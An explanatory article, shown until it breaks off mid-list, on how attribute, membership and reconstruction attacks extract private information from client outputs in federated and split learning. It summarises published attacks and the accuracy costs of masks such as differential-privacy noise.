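# Masking Client Outputs Against Attribute and Membership Inference in Federated and Split Learning

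## What does a client send, and what is a mask meant to hide?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each compute something from their own data and send the result to a server, which combines the results into one model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Split learning, a related method, divides a neural network so that the data owner runs the first layers and the server runs the rest. In both methods, the owner sends numbers computed from the raw data instead of the data themselves, but a curious server operator can sometimes infer from those numbers things the owner never meant to share.

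The client is the party that holds the private data, and a client output is anything it computes from that data and sends out. A mask is any change the client makes to an output before sending it, so that the server can infer less from it.

In the example used here for all the settings, a phone holds its owner's photos of faces, and an app has to detect whether the person in a photo is smiling. The phone is the client, and a company's server helps train the model, run the finished model, or both. The company needs to know whether the person is smiling, but not the person's gender or whether a particular photo was in the phone's album during training.

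### What leaves the phone

In federated averaging, the method that McMahan and colleagues proposed, a round starts when the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the phones. Each of these phones trains the model on its own photos for a few passes. At every step it computes a gradient (the direction in which to change the model's weights so that the error falls) and moves the weights a little that way. It then sends the changed weights back. The server takes an average in which a phone with more photos counts for more:

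new model = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the model from phone k, nₖ is the number of photos on that phone, and n is the total. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still lists this as the most widely used way to combine updates. The client output is the model update, which blends the effects of all the photos on the phone.

McMahan and colleagues noted that updates can leak data. For example, if a model takes a plain list of words as its input, the non-zero gradients show exactly which words the user typed. The researchers expected data to be harder to recover from the sum of many gradients from a dense image network. They also pointed out that an update can never contain more information than the data used to compute it, but this limit still allows an update to reveal all of that data.

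Split learning sends more specific information, about one photo at a time. In the first version, which Gupta and Raskar (2018) describe in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, the phone runs a photo through its own layers and sends the server the resulting numbers, called activations, together with the label ("smiling"). The server runs the remaining layers and compares its prediction with the label. It then works backwards through its layers and returns the gradient at the point of division, which the phone uses to adjust its own layers. By the chain rule, the result is the same as training the whole network on one machine. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) call the phone's last layer the cut layer in *Split learning for health*. The server receives separate activations for every photo on every pass through the album.

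Vepakomma and colleagues also describe a U-shaped version, in which the phone keeps the last few layers as well as the first, so the labels never leave it. But the phone now computes the error and sends gradients to the server, so it has to protect gradients as well as activations, which is easy to miss. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which the activations had passed a privacy test, but the protection failed once the attacker could also use the gradients. *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning* (Qiu, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2023) studies a system in which the server runs the first layers and the phone runs the last ones, so the phone sends only gradients.

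Split inference uses the same division after training. *DRAG* (2025) traces the idea to 2017 work by Kang and colleagues, who wanted faster answers and lower battery use. The phone runs its layers on a new photo and sends the activations to the server, which finishes the computation. Neither side sends labels or gradients. Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, stress that the phone's share is usually shallow, because phones have limited computing power, and that shallow layers keep more of the original image in their activations. Deeper layers filter out more of what the task does not need.

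Logit-based federated learning, also known as federated distillation, keeps the whole model on the phone. Phones can even use models of different designs. What they share is a public set of photos, often without labels. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, set out the usual round:

1. Each phone trains its own model on its own photos.
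2. The server picks some of the public photos, and each phone sends back its predictions for them. These are usually logits, the raw scores for each class before the model turns them into probabilities.
3. The server combines the scores, for instance by averaging them, and returns the result.
4. Each phone trains its model to agree with the combined scores.

Here the client output describes public photos, and the private album affects it only through the model, so the exposure is less direct. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* that a server can still use the scores to train a working copy of a client's model, even when the public data are unrelated to the private data. The server can then use the copy to try attacks that need access to a model.

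In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same people. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that has credit records and an online shop that has purchases. In the split form, each party runs its own first layers and sends the activations to a server, which joins them and runs the remaining layers.

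### Three guessing games

Researchers define attacks as games in which the attacker guesses a secret and its success is compared with chance. In *SoK*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) systematically reviewed the definitions in use and found versions of the same attack that differ in small details but give substantially different results. In most of their games the attacker receives a trained model, whereas in the versions below it receives a client output.

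In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. A referee draws a training set, trains a model on it and flips a fair coin. Depending on the result, the referee gives the attacker either a photo from the training set or a fresh photo from the same population. The attacker has to say which it is, and a blind guess is right half the time.

In attribute inference, the attacker tries to infer a private property of a record, such as the gender of the person in a photo. The property need not be something that anyone entered as data. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), for example, treats an attribute as exposed whenever an attacker can recover it statistically from the output. The chance level is the score an attacker could get without seeing the output. If 60% of the people in the photos are women, guessing "woman" every time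 is right 60% of the time.

Reconstruction means rebuilding the input. Since a rebuilt face is never exact, the game needs a measure of distance and a threshold, and the attacker wins if the rebuilt face is within that threshold of the original. Here too, a blind guess can do better than expected, because an average face slightly resembles many faces. An attacker who fails at reconstruction may still succeed at attribute inference, since a picture too blurred to count as a reconstruction can still show whether the person is a man or a woman.

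To compare attacks with different chance levels, Salem and colleagues use the advantage:

advantage = (success rate − G) / (1 − G)

where G is the success rate of the best guess without the output. An attack that names the gender correctly 80% of the time, where G is 60%, has an advantage of 0.5. It has gone half the way from guesswork to certainty. A bare "80% accuracy" hides this, and in a population where 80% are women it would mean no leak at all.

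### A photo now, or a photo then

These games cover two secrets that the literature tends to conflate. One is a property of the record the client is currently processing, and the other is whether a record was used in past training. The term "model inversion" adds to the confusion. Salem and colleagues point out that the first formal definition of attribute inference used this name, while Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, use it for reconstructing the input.

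The distinction matters because a mask can protect one secret without protecting the other. If the company trains its smile model so that no single photo has much influence on it, membership in the training set is hard to infer. But the activations a phone sends for a new photo may still reveal the person's gender, because that leak comes from the photo and doesn't depend on what the model memorized. Conversely, a client may remove gender from its activations while the model still behaves differently on photos it trained on.

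In split inference, the concern is mainly attribute inference, because the new photo need not have been in anyone's training set. For model updates and shared predictions, membership inference is the more common concern. Split learning raises both concerns, since every photo the phone processes is also a training photo.

Bai and colleagues distinguish record-level attacks, in which the attacker tries to learn whether any client trained on a record, from source-level attacks, in which the attacker tries to learn which client did. If several hospitals train a model together, a record-level attack can reveal that a person was a patient, and a source-level attack can reveal at which hospital.

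### What the attacker knows

Most work on masks assumes an honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest") server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious server departs from the protocol. Shabbir and colleagues describe one such attack on split learning, feature-space hijacking, in which the server uses the training process to steer the client's layers towards activations it can already turn back into images. Testing a mask only against an honest-but-curious server does not show whether it resists this attack.

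The line between the two is not very clear. Shi and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious although it chooses which public photos the clients must score, a choice that such protocols normally leave to the server. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, the server plays no part in choosing the public data. The two papers therefore report results for attackers of different strength under nearly the same name.

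A second assumption, made by Gupta and Raskar, is that a server cannot invert activations without knowing the client's weights, and that it cannot find those weights. They argued that a fully connected layer with N outputs has at least N! equivalent orderings, so for 4,096 outputs, a search at one try per second would outlast the age of the universe. The count is right, but the server does not need the exact weights. A stand-in that behaves the same way is enough, and Shabbir and colleagues list attacks that train one from the activations. Also, when several clients take part in Gupta and Raskar's scheme, each passes its layers on to the next, so a single client colluding with the server could reveal them. Later work often assumes that the attacker has this knowledge. Qiu and colleagues give their server the client-side weights and call that realistic, and Deng and colleagues allow a surrogate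 of the client's layers, including their design and parameters.

The third thing an attacker may have is auxiliary data, records similar to the private ones. With these, attribute inference becomes ordinary supervised learning. The server takes face photos of people whose gender it knows, runs them through its copy of the phone's layers, and trains a classifier to predict gender from the activations. It then applies the classifier to what the real phone sends. According to Shabbir and colleagues, the auxiliary data only needs a distribution similar to that of the private data. If the phone adds a mask, the attacker's natural response is to apply the same mask to the auxiliary activations and train the classifier on those. An attacker who does this is called adaptive.

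### Measuring the leak and the cost

Attack accuracy is the share of correct guesses. For membership, researchers usually compute it on equal numbers of members and non-members, so that random guessing gives 50%. The AUC, or area under the curve, does not depend on a fixed cut-off between "yes" and "no". It is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5.

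Both numbers are averages, and *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) argues that averages are the wrong way to measure an attack. It compares two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. The two have the same accuracy, even though A does severe harm to the users it exposes and B is practically useless.

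The problem also occurs with real models. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that guesses an image was in the training set when the model's error on it is small. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where it should have been most reliable. It was good at identifying images that were not in the training set but could not reliably identify those that were.

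They recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack correctly identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members), such as 0.1%. The simple attack scores 0% on that measure. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes this kind of worst-case measure as now usual. Most studies of attribute inference still report accuracy or AUC, so their results are hard to compare directly with those for membership inference.

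A low attack score is weaker evidence than a high one. A successful attack proves a minimum amount of leakage, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker, with this training and this budget, did not find the leak. Politis and Pappas insist that a failed attack sets no upper limit on what a better attacker could find.

The drawback of a mask is lost utility, usually measured as the drop in task accuracy in percentage points, such as how much worse the app has become at recognising smiles. The choice of measure matters here too. Politis and Pappas report a split language model with a modified boundary between client and server whose average prediction loss rose by only 0.034 nats, within the limit its designers had set, but whose share of correctly predicted answer tokens fell from 34.79% to 18.15%. These results come from a single saved model, but the first figure alone would have suggested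 that the protection barely reduced utility.

### Differential privacy

Because failed attacks prove so little, many researchers want a guarantee that holds against every attacker, including those with auxiliary data. Differential privacy is the standard one. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two adjacent inputs d and d′ and any set S of possible outputs,

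Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Adjacent inputs usually differ in one record. When δ is zero, changing that record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A small positive δ lets the probability exceed that limit by at most δ.

This definition limits how well an attacker can infer membership. With δ at zero, an attacker who starts from even odds can be right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. That limit is 73% for ε = 1. For ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which rules out almost nothing. The true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, so at ε = 1 an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can identify at most about 0.27% of members. Interpreting ε also requires knowing what counts as a single record, because a guarantee for one photo is much weaker than the same guarantee for a whole album.

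Privacy methods differ in who adds the randomness. In the central model, a trusted party collects the raw data and randomises what it publishes, which doesn't protect people from that party. In the local model, each person randomises their own data before sending it. In *What Can We Learn Privately?*, Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) work out what local methods can learn and illustrate them with a survey technique due to Warner. Each respondent gives the true answer to a sensitive yes-or-no question with probability 2/3 and the false answer with probability 1/3. No single answer proves much, but the true share can still be estimated from the total. If 40% say yes, the true share is about 20%. Qiu and colleagues give the general rule for yes-or-no labels, which is to flip each one with probability 1 / (e^ε + 1). Warner's survey therefore has ε = ln 2, or about 0.69.

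Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that some things a central method can learn from a moderate amount of data take exponentially more data to learn when everyone protects their data by randomising it locally.

Differential privacy has a more basic problem in split inference. The phone sends one photo at a time, so any two photos count as adjacent inputs, and the definition requires their masked activations to look alike, even if one shows a smiling face and the other a frowning one. By the same arithmetic as before, at ε = 1 no server could correctly tell smiles from frowns more than 73% of the time if the two are equally common. Deng and colleagues conclude that plain differential privacy does not suit split inference, and they turn to guarantees about how accurately an attacker can rebuild the input.

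### Kinds of mask

Masks also differ in whether they require retraining the client's layers. A phone can add noise to its activations without changing the model, although this always reduces accuracy somewhat, according to *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026). Methods such as NoPeek retrain the client's layers so that the activations correlate less with the input, which a company that keeps its model closed will not allow.

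| Mask | What the client does before sending | Output it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Adds random numbers, often after capping the size of the values | Activations, gradients, model updates, predictions |
| Learned removal of features | Trains its layers to carry less about the input, or about one chosen attribute | Activations |
| Compression | Drops or coarsens part of the signal | Activations, model updates |
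| Label flipping | Replaces some true labels with false ones | Labels, or gradients computed from them |
| Perturbed predictions | Shifts its scores on the public data | Predictions |
| Cancelling masks (secure aggregation) | Adds random numbers that vanish when the server sums over clients | Model updates |

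## How much do unmasked outputs reveal?

Researchers have attacked every kind of output described above. The attacker recovers nearly every private feature from some unmasked outputs, but does barely better than blind guessing with others.

### Reading an attribute from activations

Suppose the company behind the smile detector wants to learn the race of the person in each photo. It can use the attack described earlier, with a classifier trained on the activations of auxiliary photos of people whose race it knows. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, assume the attacker can run photos through the client's layers but does not have their weights. The company could run photos this way by installing the app on its own phone. The auxiliary photos need not come from the same dataset as the private ones.

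Song and Shmatikov tried the attack on seven tasks, using activations from the network's last hidden layer. The last column gives the attack's advantage over a blind guess.

| What the network predicts | What the attacker infers | Blind guess | Attack | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face (UTKFace photos) | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 0.34 |
| Gender, from a face (FaceScrub photos) | Which of 500 people it is | 1.4% | 33.7% | 0.33 |
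| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 types of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 0.30 |
| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% | 0.34 |
| Score of a review | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% | 0.20 |
| Risk of death, from medical records | Age group | 16.0% | 32.5% | 0.20 |
| Identity, from a face | Whether two faces come from one photo | 68.5% | 88.0% | 0.62 |

The second row is probably the most worrying. The network was trained only to distinguish men from women, yet an attacker could use its activations to identify the right person out of 500 about one time in three. However, the attacker had a large auxiliary set, half the size of the training data.

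An attacker who has the network's weights but fewer labelled examples can still reuse its layers. Song and Shmatikov attached new final layers to the trained networks and fine-tuned them on labelled sets 2–10% the size of the original training data. On FaceScrub, these networks identified people 7 to 15 percentage points more accurately than networks trained from scratch on the same photos. On the medical records, reusing the layers had no real benefit, and the reused network did slightly worse at three of the five labelled-set sizes.

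### Why networks learn more than the task

Race and gender are barely correlated in the photos, so correlation is unlikely to explain the effect. Song and Shmatikov measured a correlation of 0.035, where 0 means none and 1 is perfect. They call the effect overlearning, meaning that a network trained for one purpose also learns to represent properties unrelated to that purpose.

The attack works even when the network is trained on faces of only one race. Song and Shmatikov trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and tested them on faces of four races. The attack inferred race correctly 60.8% to 62.0% of the time, almost the same as the 62.2% for the classifier trained on all the races.

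This happens partly because ordinary training rewards correct answers about gender and does not penalise leftover information about anything else. A network also has to learn general features of faces before it can classify gender, and those features serve other purposes equally well. Song and Shmatikov compared a gender classifier with a network trained to predict the sensitive attribute and found that their lower layers had learned very similar features very early in training.

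They conjecture that varied training data make this worse. To test this, they trained one gender classifier on photos of 50 people and another on equally many photos of 500 people. The second network's layers moved further from their random starting point, which suggests it had learned a more complex representation. But this comparison measured how much the layers changed, not how much they leaked, so it supports the conjecture only indirectly.

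### Finding the features behind a gradient

Gradients can leak more than activations. In the system Qiu and colleagues studied, the client sends only gradients. The server's layers process features the server already has, and the client's layers add the private ones.

The label is the easiest thing to recover. With the usual cross-entropy loss and a yes-or-no label y, the gradient at the network's final output is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of "yes". If p is 0.3, the gradient is 0.3 when the label is "no" and −0.7 when it is "yes", so the sign alone reveals the label. The gradient at the cut layer is p − y multiplied by terms that depend on the client's layers and the private features.

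In Qiu and colleagues' attack, EXACT, the server lists all combinations of private features and labels, computes the gradient that each would produce, and chooses the combination whose gradient is closest to the one it received. It can compute these gradients because it knows the client's weights. In the main test on US census records, the private data were gender, race, relationship, marital status and the label (whether the person earned over $50,000). There were 2 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 2 = 840 possible combinations, and the attack took 16.8 seconds per record.

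Qiu and colleagues measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of the attacker's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases the attacker finds. A perfect score is 1. On records the model had not trained on, the attack scored 1 for the label and between 0.988 and 0.998 for the four features. An attacker who guessed from the server's own features scored 0.79 for gender but only 0.33 for race and 0.17 for marital status. The attack scored above 0.93 for all the private features in Portuguese bank-marketing data, and between 0.80 and 0.90 in a much larger set of advertising data from the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

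The attack did worse when Qiu and colleagues treated all seven categorical census features as private. The number of possible combinations passed a million, and the score for race fell to 0.25, although the attack still recovered the label perfectly. It also did badly on features the model hardly used. Adding one such feature to the Taobao test left the model's accuracy unchanged, but the attack scored only 0.06 on that feature and did worse on the others. This makes sense because a private feature can affect the gradient only through the client's layers.

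EXACT also depends on a precise match. After Qiu and colleagues capped the gradients and added a little noise, the score for gender fell from 0.998 to 0.365, while the census model's AUC stayed at 0.89. The new score is far below the 0.79 that the server could get by ignoring the gradient, so the noise broke this particular search. The low score does not show how much a different attacker could still learn from the noisy gradient.

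### Shadow models in split learning

To infer membership, an attacker needs to know how a network behaves on photos it has trained on and on photos it has not. It cannot see this directly in the real client, so it trains an imitation, called a shadow model, on data of its own. Bai and colleagues trace the method to work by Shokri and colleagues. It runs as follows:

1. The attacker collects photos similar to the private ones and sets some of them aside.
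2. It trains a shadow model of the same design on the rest.
3. It runs both groups through the shadow model and marks each output as "trained on" or "not trained on".
4. It trains a classifier to tell these outputs apart.
5. It gives the classifier the real network's output for the photo in question.

In *P3SL*, Fan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference on split learning with seven simulated clients, a standard image network (VGG16) and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. When the shadow and target models had both trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data), the attack was right 77% of the time with the cut at the first of ten positions and 75% or 76% of the time at the other nine, an advantage of about 0.5. They give no true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many members the attacker could identify with confidence.

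Fan and colleagues then gave the two models different amounts of training, with the cut at the fifth position. The attack's accuracy fell to between 48% and 51%. They treat this as evidence that the system resists membership inference.

The fall reflects a weak attack, since the target trained for 50 epochs was as exposed as before. A shadow model also trained for 50 epochs still gave 76% against it, while shadow models trained for 30 and 70 epochs gave 48.9% and 48.2%. A real server could easily match its shadow model's training to the target's, because it takes part in every training step and can count them. It could also save a copy of its shadow model after each epoch and use whichever fits. In Fan and colleagues' system, the clients even upload their layers to the server every five epochs.

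A score so close to 50% may also just mean that the classifier's cut-off between "yes" and "no" no longer suited the target. The AUC would have helped to check this.

A related mismatch arises when two networks learn the same features but store them in a different order. *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* (2023) found that this misalignment weakens attacks that use the model's internals, but that attackers can partly correct it. On CIFAR-10, realigning the shadow models raised the true-positive rate by 4.5% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

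Fan and colleagues' other result is better evidence of protection because the target model itself had changed. They retrained it with a penalty on large weights, which discourages a network from memorising its data, and the attack fell to 50–51% even with matched stages. However, they do not report how accurately the penalised models classified images, so any loss of accuracy is unknown.

### Predictions on public photos

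In federated distillation, the server receives only a client's scores on public data. Shi and colleagues built two attacks that need only these scores. They simulated ten clients under three versions of the method (FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus), using image datasets and shopping records, and varied how unevenly labels were spread among the clients.

The first attack estimates the mix of labels in a client's private data. The server picks equal numbers of public photos from every class and averages the probabilities the client returns for them. A model trained on many cats tends to assign a higher probability to "cat", even for photos of other things. In a trial where cats and trucks were overrepresented in the training data, photos of horses received an average probability of 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck". On CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven labels, the estimated share of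 each class under DS-FL was off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for a random guess.

The second attack infers membership, and adapts the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues. The server slips the photo in question into the public batch and notes the probability p that the client's model gives to the correct label. It converts this into a score:

φ = log(p / (1 − p))

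The server then needs reference models that never trained on the photo. Their scores form a bell curve, and the server checks how far out on that curve the client's score lies. For example, if the reference scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the client scores 2.0, only about 2% of models that had not trained on the photo would score that high, which suggests that the client's model did train on it.

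Good reference models are hard to get because the server has no data like the client's. If the clients have similar mixes of labels, the server can use the other nine clients' models. Otherwise, it can train imitations of the target on the target's own public scores, which is similar to the model stealing that Wan and colleagues study. These imitations reproduce the target's general behaviour but much less of its extra confidence on private training photos.

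With 32 imitations per client and fairly even labels, the attack gave these results under DS-FL:

| Private data | Accuracy of clients' local models | Members found at 1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.6% | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, with different classes in the public data | 53.2% | 34.6% | 0.90 |
| CINIC-10 (a harder image set) | 39.3% | 17.3% | 0.86 |
| Shopping records | 82.6% | 5.9% | 0.67 |
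| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 78.8% | 1.9% | 0.54 |

Blind guessing would find 1% of members at that false-positive rate, so the attack is strong on CIFAR-10 and close to useless on Fashion-MNIST. Overfitting probably explains the difference. Each client had only about 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, and its model did much better on those than on new ones. Fashion-MNIST's clothing images are easier to classify, so a model behaves much the same whether or not it has seen an image before. Longer private training made the leak worse. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, going from two to six epochs per round raised the share of members found from 8.1% to 15.4%.

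The figures in the table come from the first round of collaboration, and the imitation attack weakened over later rounds before levelling off. Very uneven labels also cut its CIFAR-10 figure to 12.9%, because a model trained mostly on cats is confident about any cat. The attack also requires the server to choose the public photos. If a client refuses to score photos from its own training data, the server can estimate the missing scores from an imitation of the client or from noisy versions of the photo. In a test that used the other clients as references, these workarounds still found 4.5% and 4.2% of members.

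Shared predictions seem to leak less than model updates. For comparison, Shi and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which a server with access to the updates inferred membership on CIFAR-100 with 92.1% accuracy.

### Where to cut the network

A client can try to reveal less by running more of the layers itself, which generally helps against reconstruction. Fan and colleagues rebuilt images using UnSplit, an attack that needs only the design of the client's layers, and scored their similarity to the originals from 0 to 1. The similarity was 0.53 with the cut at the first or second position, 0.43 at the third and 0.37 at the tenth. Even under heavy noise it stayed between 0.33 and 0.36, so 0.37 is near the bottom of the range for this attack. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by He and colleagues that also found reconstruction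 much harder from deeper layers.

Stronger attacks may reduce the benefit. SDAR, which *LightSplit* (2026) describes, trains a stand-in for the client's layers on auxiliary data, and *DRAG* uses an image-generating diffusion model to guide the reconstruction. For language models, *What Does the Server See?* (2026) cites a proof that different texts almost always produce different activations, so depth alone does not erase the input, although it may make the input harder to find. In *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a review of attacks on split learning, Khan and Michalas (2025) conclude that the risk comes from the method itself and is not tied to one architecture or task.

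Attributes can survive depth as well, since Song and Shmatikov inferred race from the last hidden layer of the network.

Membership leakage may even increase with depth. In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) gave attackers access to only some of a model's layers. Reconstruction relied heavily on the first layers, whereas membership inference depended more on the last ones. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) also found that later layers leak more about membership, and that gradients leak more than the layers' outputs do. *Stolen Memories* (2019) found some leakage in every layer, and an attack that combined the layers outperformed an attack on any single one.

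This is a problem for ordinary split learning, because the server holds the last layers wherever the client cuts the network. It may also help explain why Fan and colleagues' membership inference results barely changed with the depth of the cut. Another possible reason is that they tested a narrow range of depths. They counted normalisation and pooling steps as separate positions, so even the tenth position came after only four of VGG16's thirteen convolutional layers.

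A deeper cut also means more work for the client. In an example from Fan and colleagues, moving from the first position to the deepest raised a device's peak power from 4.3 to 6.3 watts. Total energy use fell from 903 to 633 kilojoules, because deeper activations are smaller and take less energy to send, but the higher peak can overheat a small device. A Jetson Nano, a credit-card-sized computer, could run all ten positions in a room at 20 °C with its fan on, but only two at 30 °C with the fan off. A Raspberry Pi without a fan could run only the first. Because its settings gave privacy a high priority, it had to make up for the shallow cut by adding more noise than any of the other six devices.

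## What does random noise on activations buy, and what does it cost?

A client that cannot run more layers can add random noise to its activations instead. Enough noise gives a differential-privacy guarantee that holds against every attacker, but it can also hide the smile the company's app has to detect.

### Setting the amount of noise

The client first limits its activation vector, the list of all the numbers at the cut layer, to a chosen maximum length C by scaling down any longer vector. Any two vectors can then differ by at most 2C, which happens when both have length C and point in opposite directions. Researchers call this largest possible difference the sensitivity.

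The client then adds a separate random number to each activation. For Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, the usual standard deviation is

σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ)) / ε

Halving ε therefore doubles the noise. Du, Yue and colleagues (2023) apply this method to language models in *DP-Forward*. They note that the formula does not hold for ε above 1, and they calculate the noise numerically in that range. The choice of C matters little if the client scales every vector to exactly length C, because signal and noise then grow in proportion.

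Laplace noise produces extreme values more often than Gaussian noise but gives a guarantee with δ = 0. Its scale is sensitivity / ε, where sensitivity is the sum of the absolute differences over all the numbers. This sum is usually larger than the Euclidean distance used for Gaussian noise.

### How ε limits the server's guesses

The earlier limit on a membership guess, e^ε / (1 + e^ε), follows from Bayes' rule. If the server considers two possibilities equally likely, its odds after seeing an output equal the output's probability under one possibility divided by its probability under the other, and differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε. The same limit therefore applies when the server tries to tell which of two photos the phone has just sent. It rises from 52.5% at ε = 0.1, little better than a coin toss, to 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5, which is almost no guarantee. A δ of 10⁻⁵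 raises these figures by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

When the server has to choose among k equally likely answers, the limit on its accuracy becomes e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1). The limit applies equally to the intended task and to attacks, so it provides a quick check on published results. If a system's accuracy on noisy activations is above the limit, its ε cannot cover the whole photo.

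Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking*, trained an image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and attacked its activations while lowering their ε from 5 to 0.1. Only ε = 0.1 stopped the attacker from reconstructing the images, and at that level accuracy fell from 51% to 39%.

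A true ε of 0.1 for each image would reduce accuracy much further: the server could pick the right class out of 100 only about 1.1% of the time. The 39% suggests that the guarantee covered something smaller than a whole image, or that the test images carried no noise. The experiment still shows how much of this particular noise the attack could withstand, but its ε is not comparable with the limits above.

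### Why long activation vectors are a problem

A ResNet50 image network cut partway through can send 512 × 28 × 28 = 401,408 numbers per photo. Take C = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The sensitivity is 2, and the formula gives

σ = 2 × 4.84 / 0.5 ≈ 19.4

for each number. The length of the whole noise vector is about σ times the square root of the number of activations, or 19.4 × 634 ≈ 12,300. The signal has a length of at most 1.

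This comparison slightly overstates the difficulty of the task. If the server knew which direction in the activation space separates smiles from frowns, it could ignore the noise in every other direction and would face a standard deviation of only 19.4. But even if all smiles produced one vector of length 1 and all frowns produced its opposite, the best possible classifier would be right only Φ(1/19.4) ≈ 52% of the time, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A single photo is therefore nearly useless at any dimension with this much Gaussian noise. A high dimension makes the task harder because the server has to learn the useful direction from examples that are noisy in all 401,408 directions.

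Du and colleagues' experiments suggest that shortening the vector helps only modestly when a network has already condensed its input. They reduced the final output of BERT, a language model, from 768 numbers to 16. At ε = 8, accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews rose from 87.4% to 88.3%. Earlier layers send up to 98,304 numbers per text, and noise there did far more damage. On one set of reviews, noise after BERT's first block left accuracy at 50%, versus 81% for noise on the final output at the same ε. Part of this difference comes from depth, since most of the processing needed for classification is complete by a late layer.

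*Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning* (Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti, 2024) avoids the problem of dimension by clamping each activation separately to between 0 and 1 and taking the sensitivity to be 1. This is correct for a single number. But the paper's CIFAR-10 activations contain 16,384 numbers per image, and two such vectors can be as far apart as √16,384 = 128, so a guarantee for the whole image would need 128 times as much noise.

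Their accuracy figures fail the check above too. At ε = 2, no server could correctly recognise more than 45% of handwritten digits when the ten classes are equally common, yet their network recognised about 74%. Their noise may well obstruct an attack, but we can infer little from the stated ε about how much.

### Where to add noise, and what other clients do

Pham and colleagues used the same kind of noise at every position in the network, so their comparisons between positions are still informative. They added the noise to the input or to various layers on the client, then trained a network to reconstruct images from the activations. Noise on the input did the most to prevent reconstruction but also hurt accuracy the most. For a similar loss of accuracy, noise in the second group of convolutional layers made the reconstructed digits about twice as dissimilar to the originals as noise in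 the first group did. Membership inference by a server colluding with a client showed the same pattern.

They also tried adding a thin layer that shrinks the activations to the size of the original image. It kept about the same accuracy as ordinary noise at the cut layer, with less leakage. They estimate that it also cut the data sent during training on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 5.3.

A client's loss of accuracy also depends on how much noise the other clients add. Pham and colleagues simulated ten clients, three of which used noise, training in turn with one server. On CIFAR-10 the clients' accuracies were:

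| Stated ε of the client | All clients use this setting | Mixed clients | Mixed clients, server practises on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.3% | 31.0% | 63.9% |
| 3 | 76.9% | 51.9% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 82.4% | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| No noise | 88.4% | 86.5% | 86.0% |

The server's model trains mostly on clean activations and gets worse at handling noisy ones, so the clients that want the most privacy lose the most accuracy. To correct this, the server copies the activations it receives, adds extra noise to the copies and trains on both versions. This recovers most of the lost accuracy at ε = 2 and lowers the other clients' accuracy by half a percentage point. The privacy guarantee still holds because the server only processes outputs it already has. A client considering noise should therefore find out how the server trains, since this can affect accuracy more than the client's own choice of ε.

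### Sending less before adding noise

Several methods try to reduce the amount of information that the noise has to hide. Mao, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking*, do this inside the activation function, the step that converts a neuron's result into its output. The common function ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Their version, R3eLU, has four steps:

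1. The client keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to 0.
2. It caps each remaining value at C.
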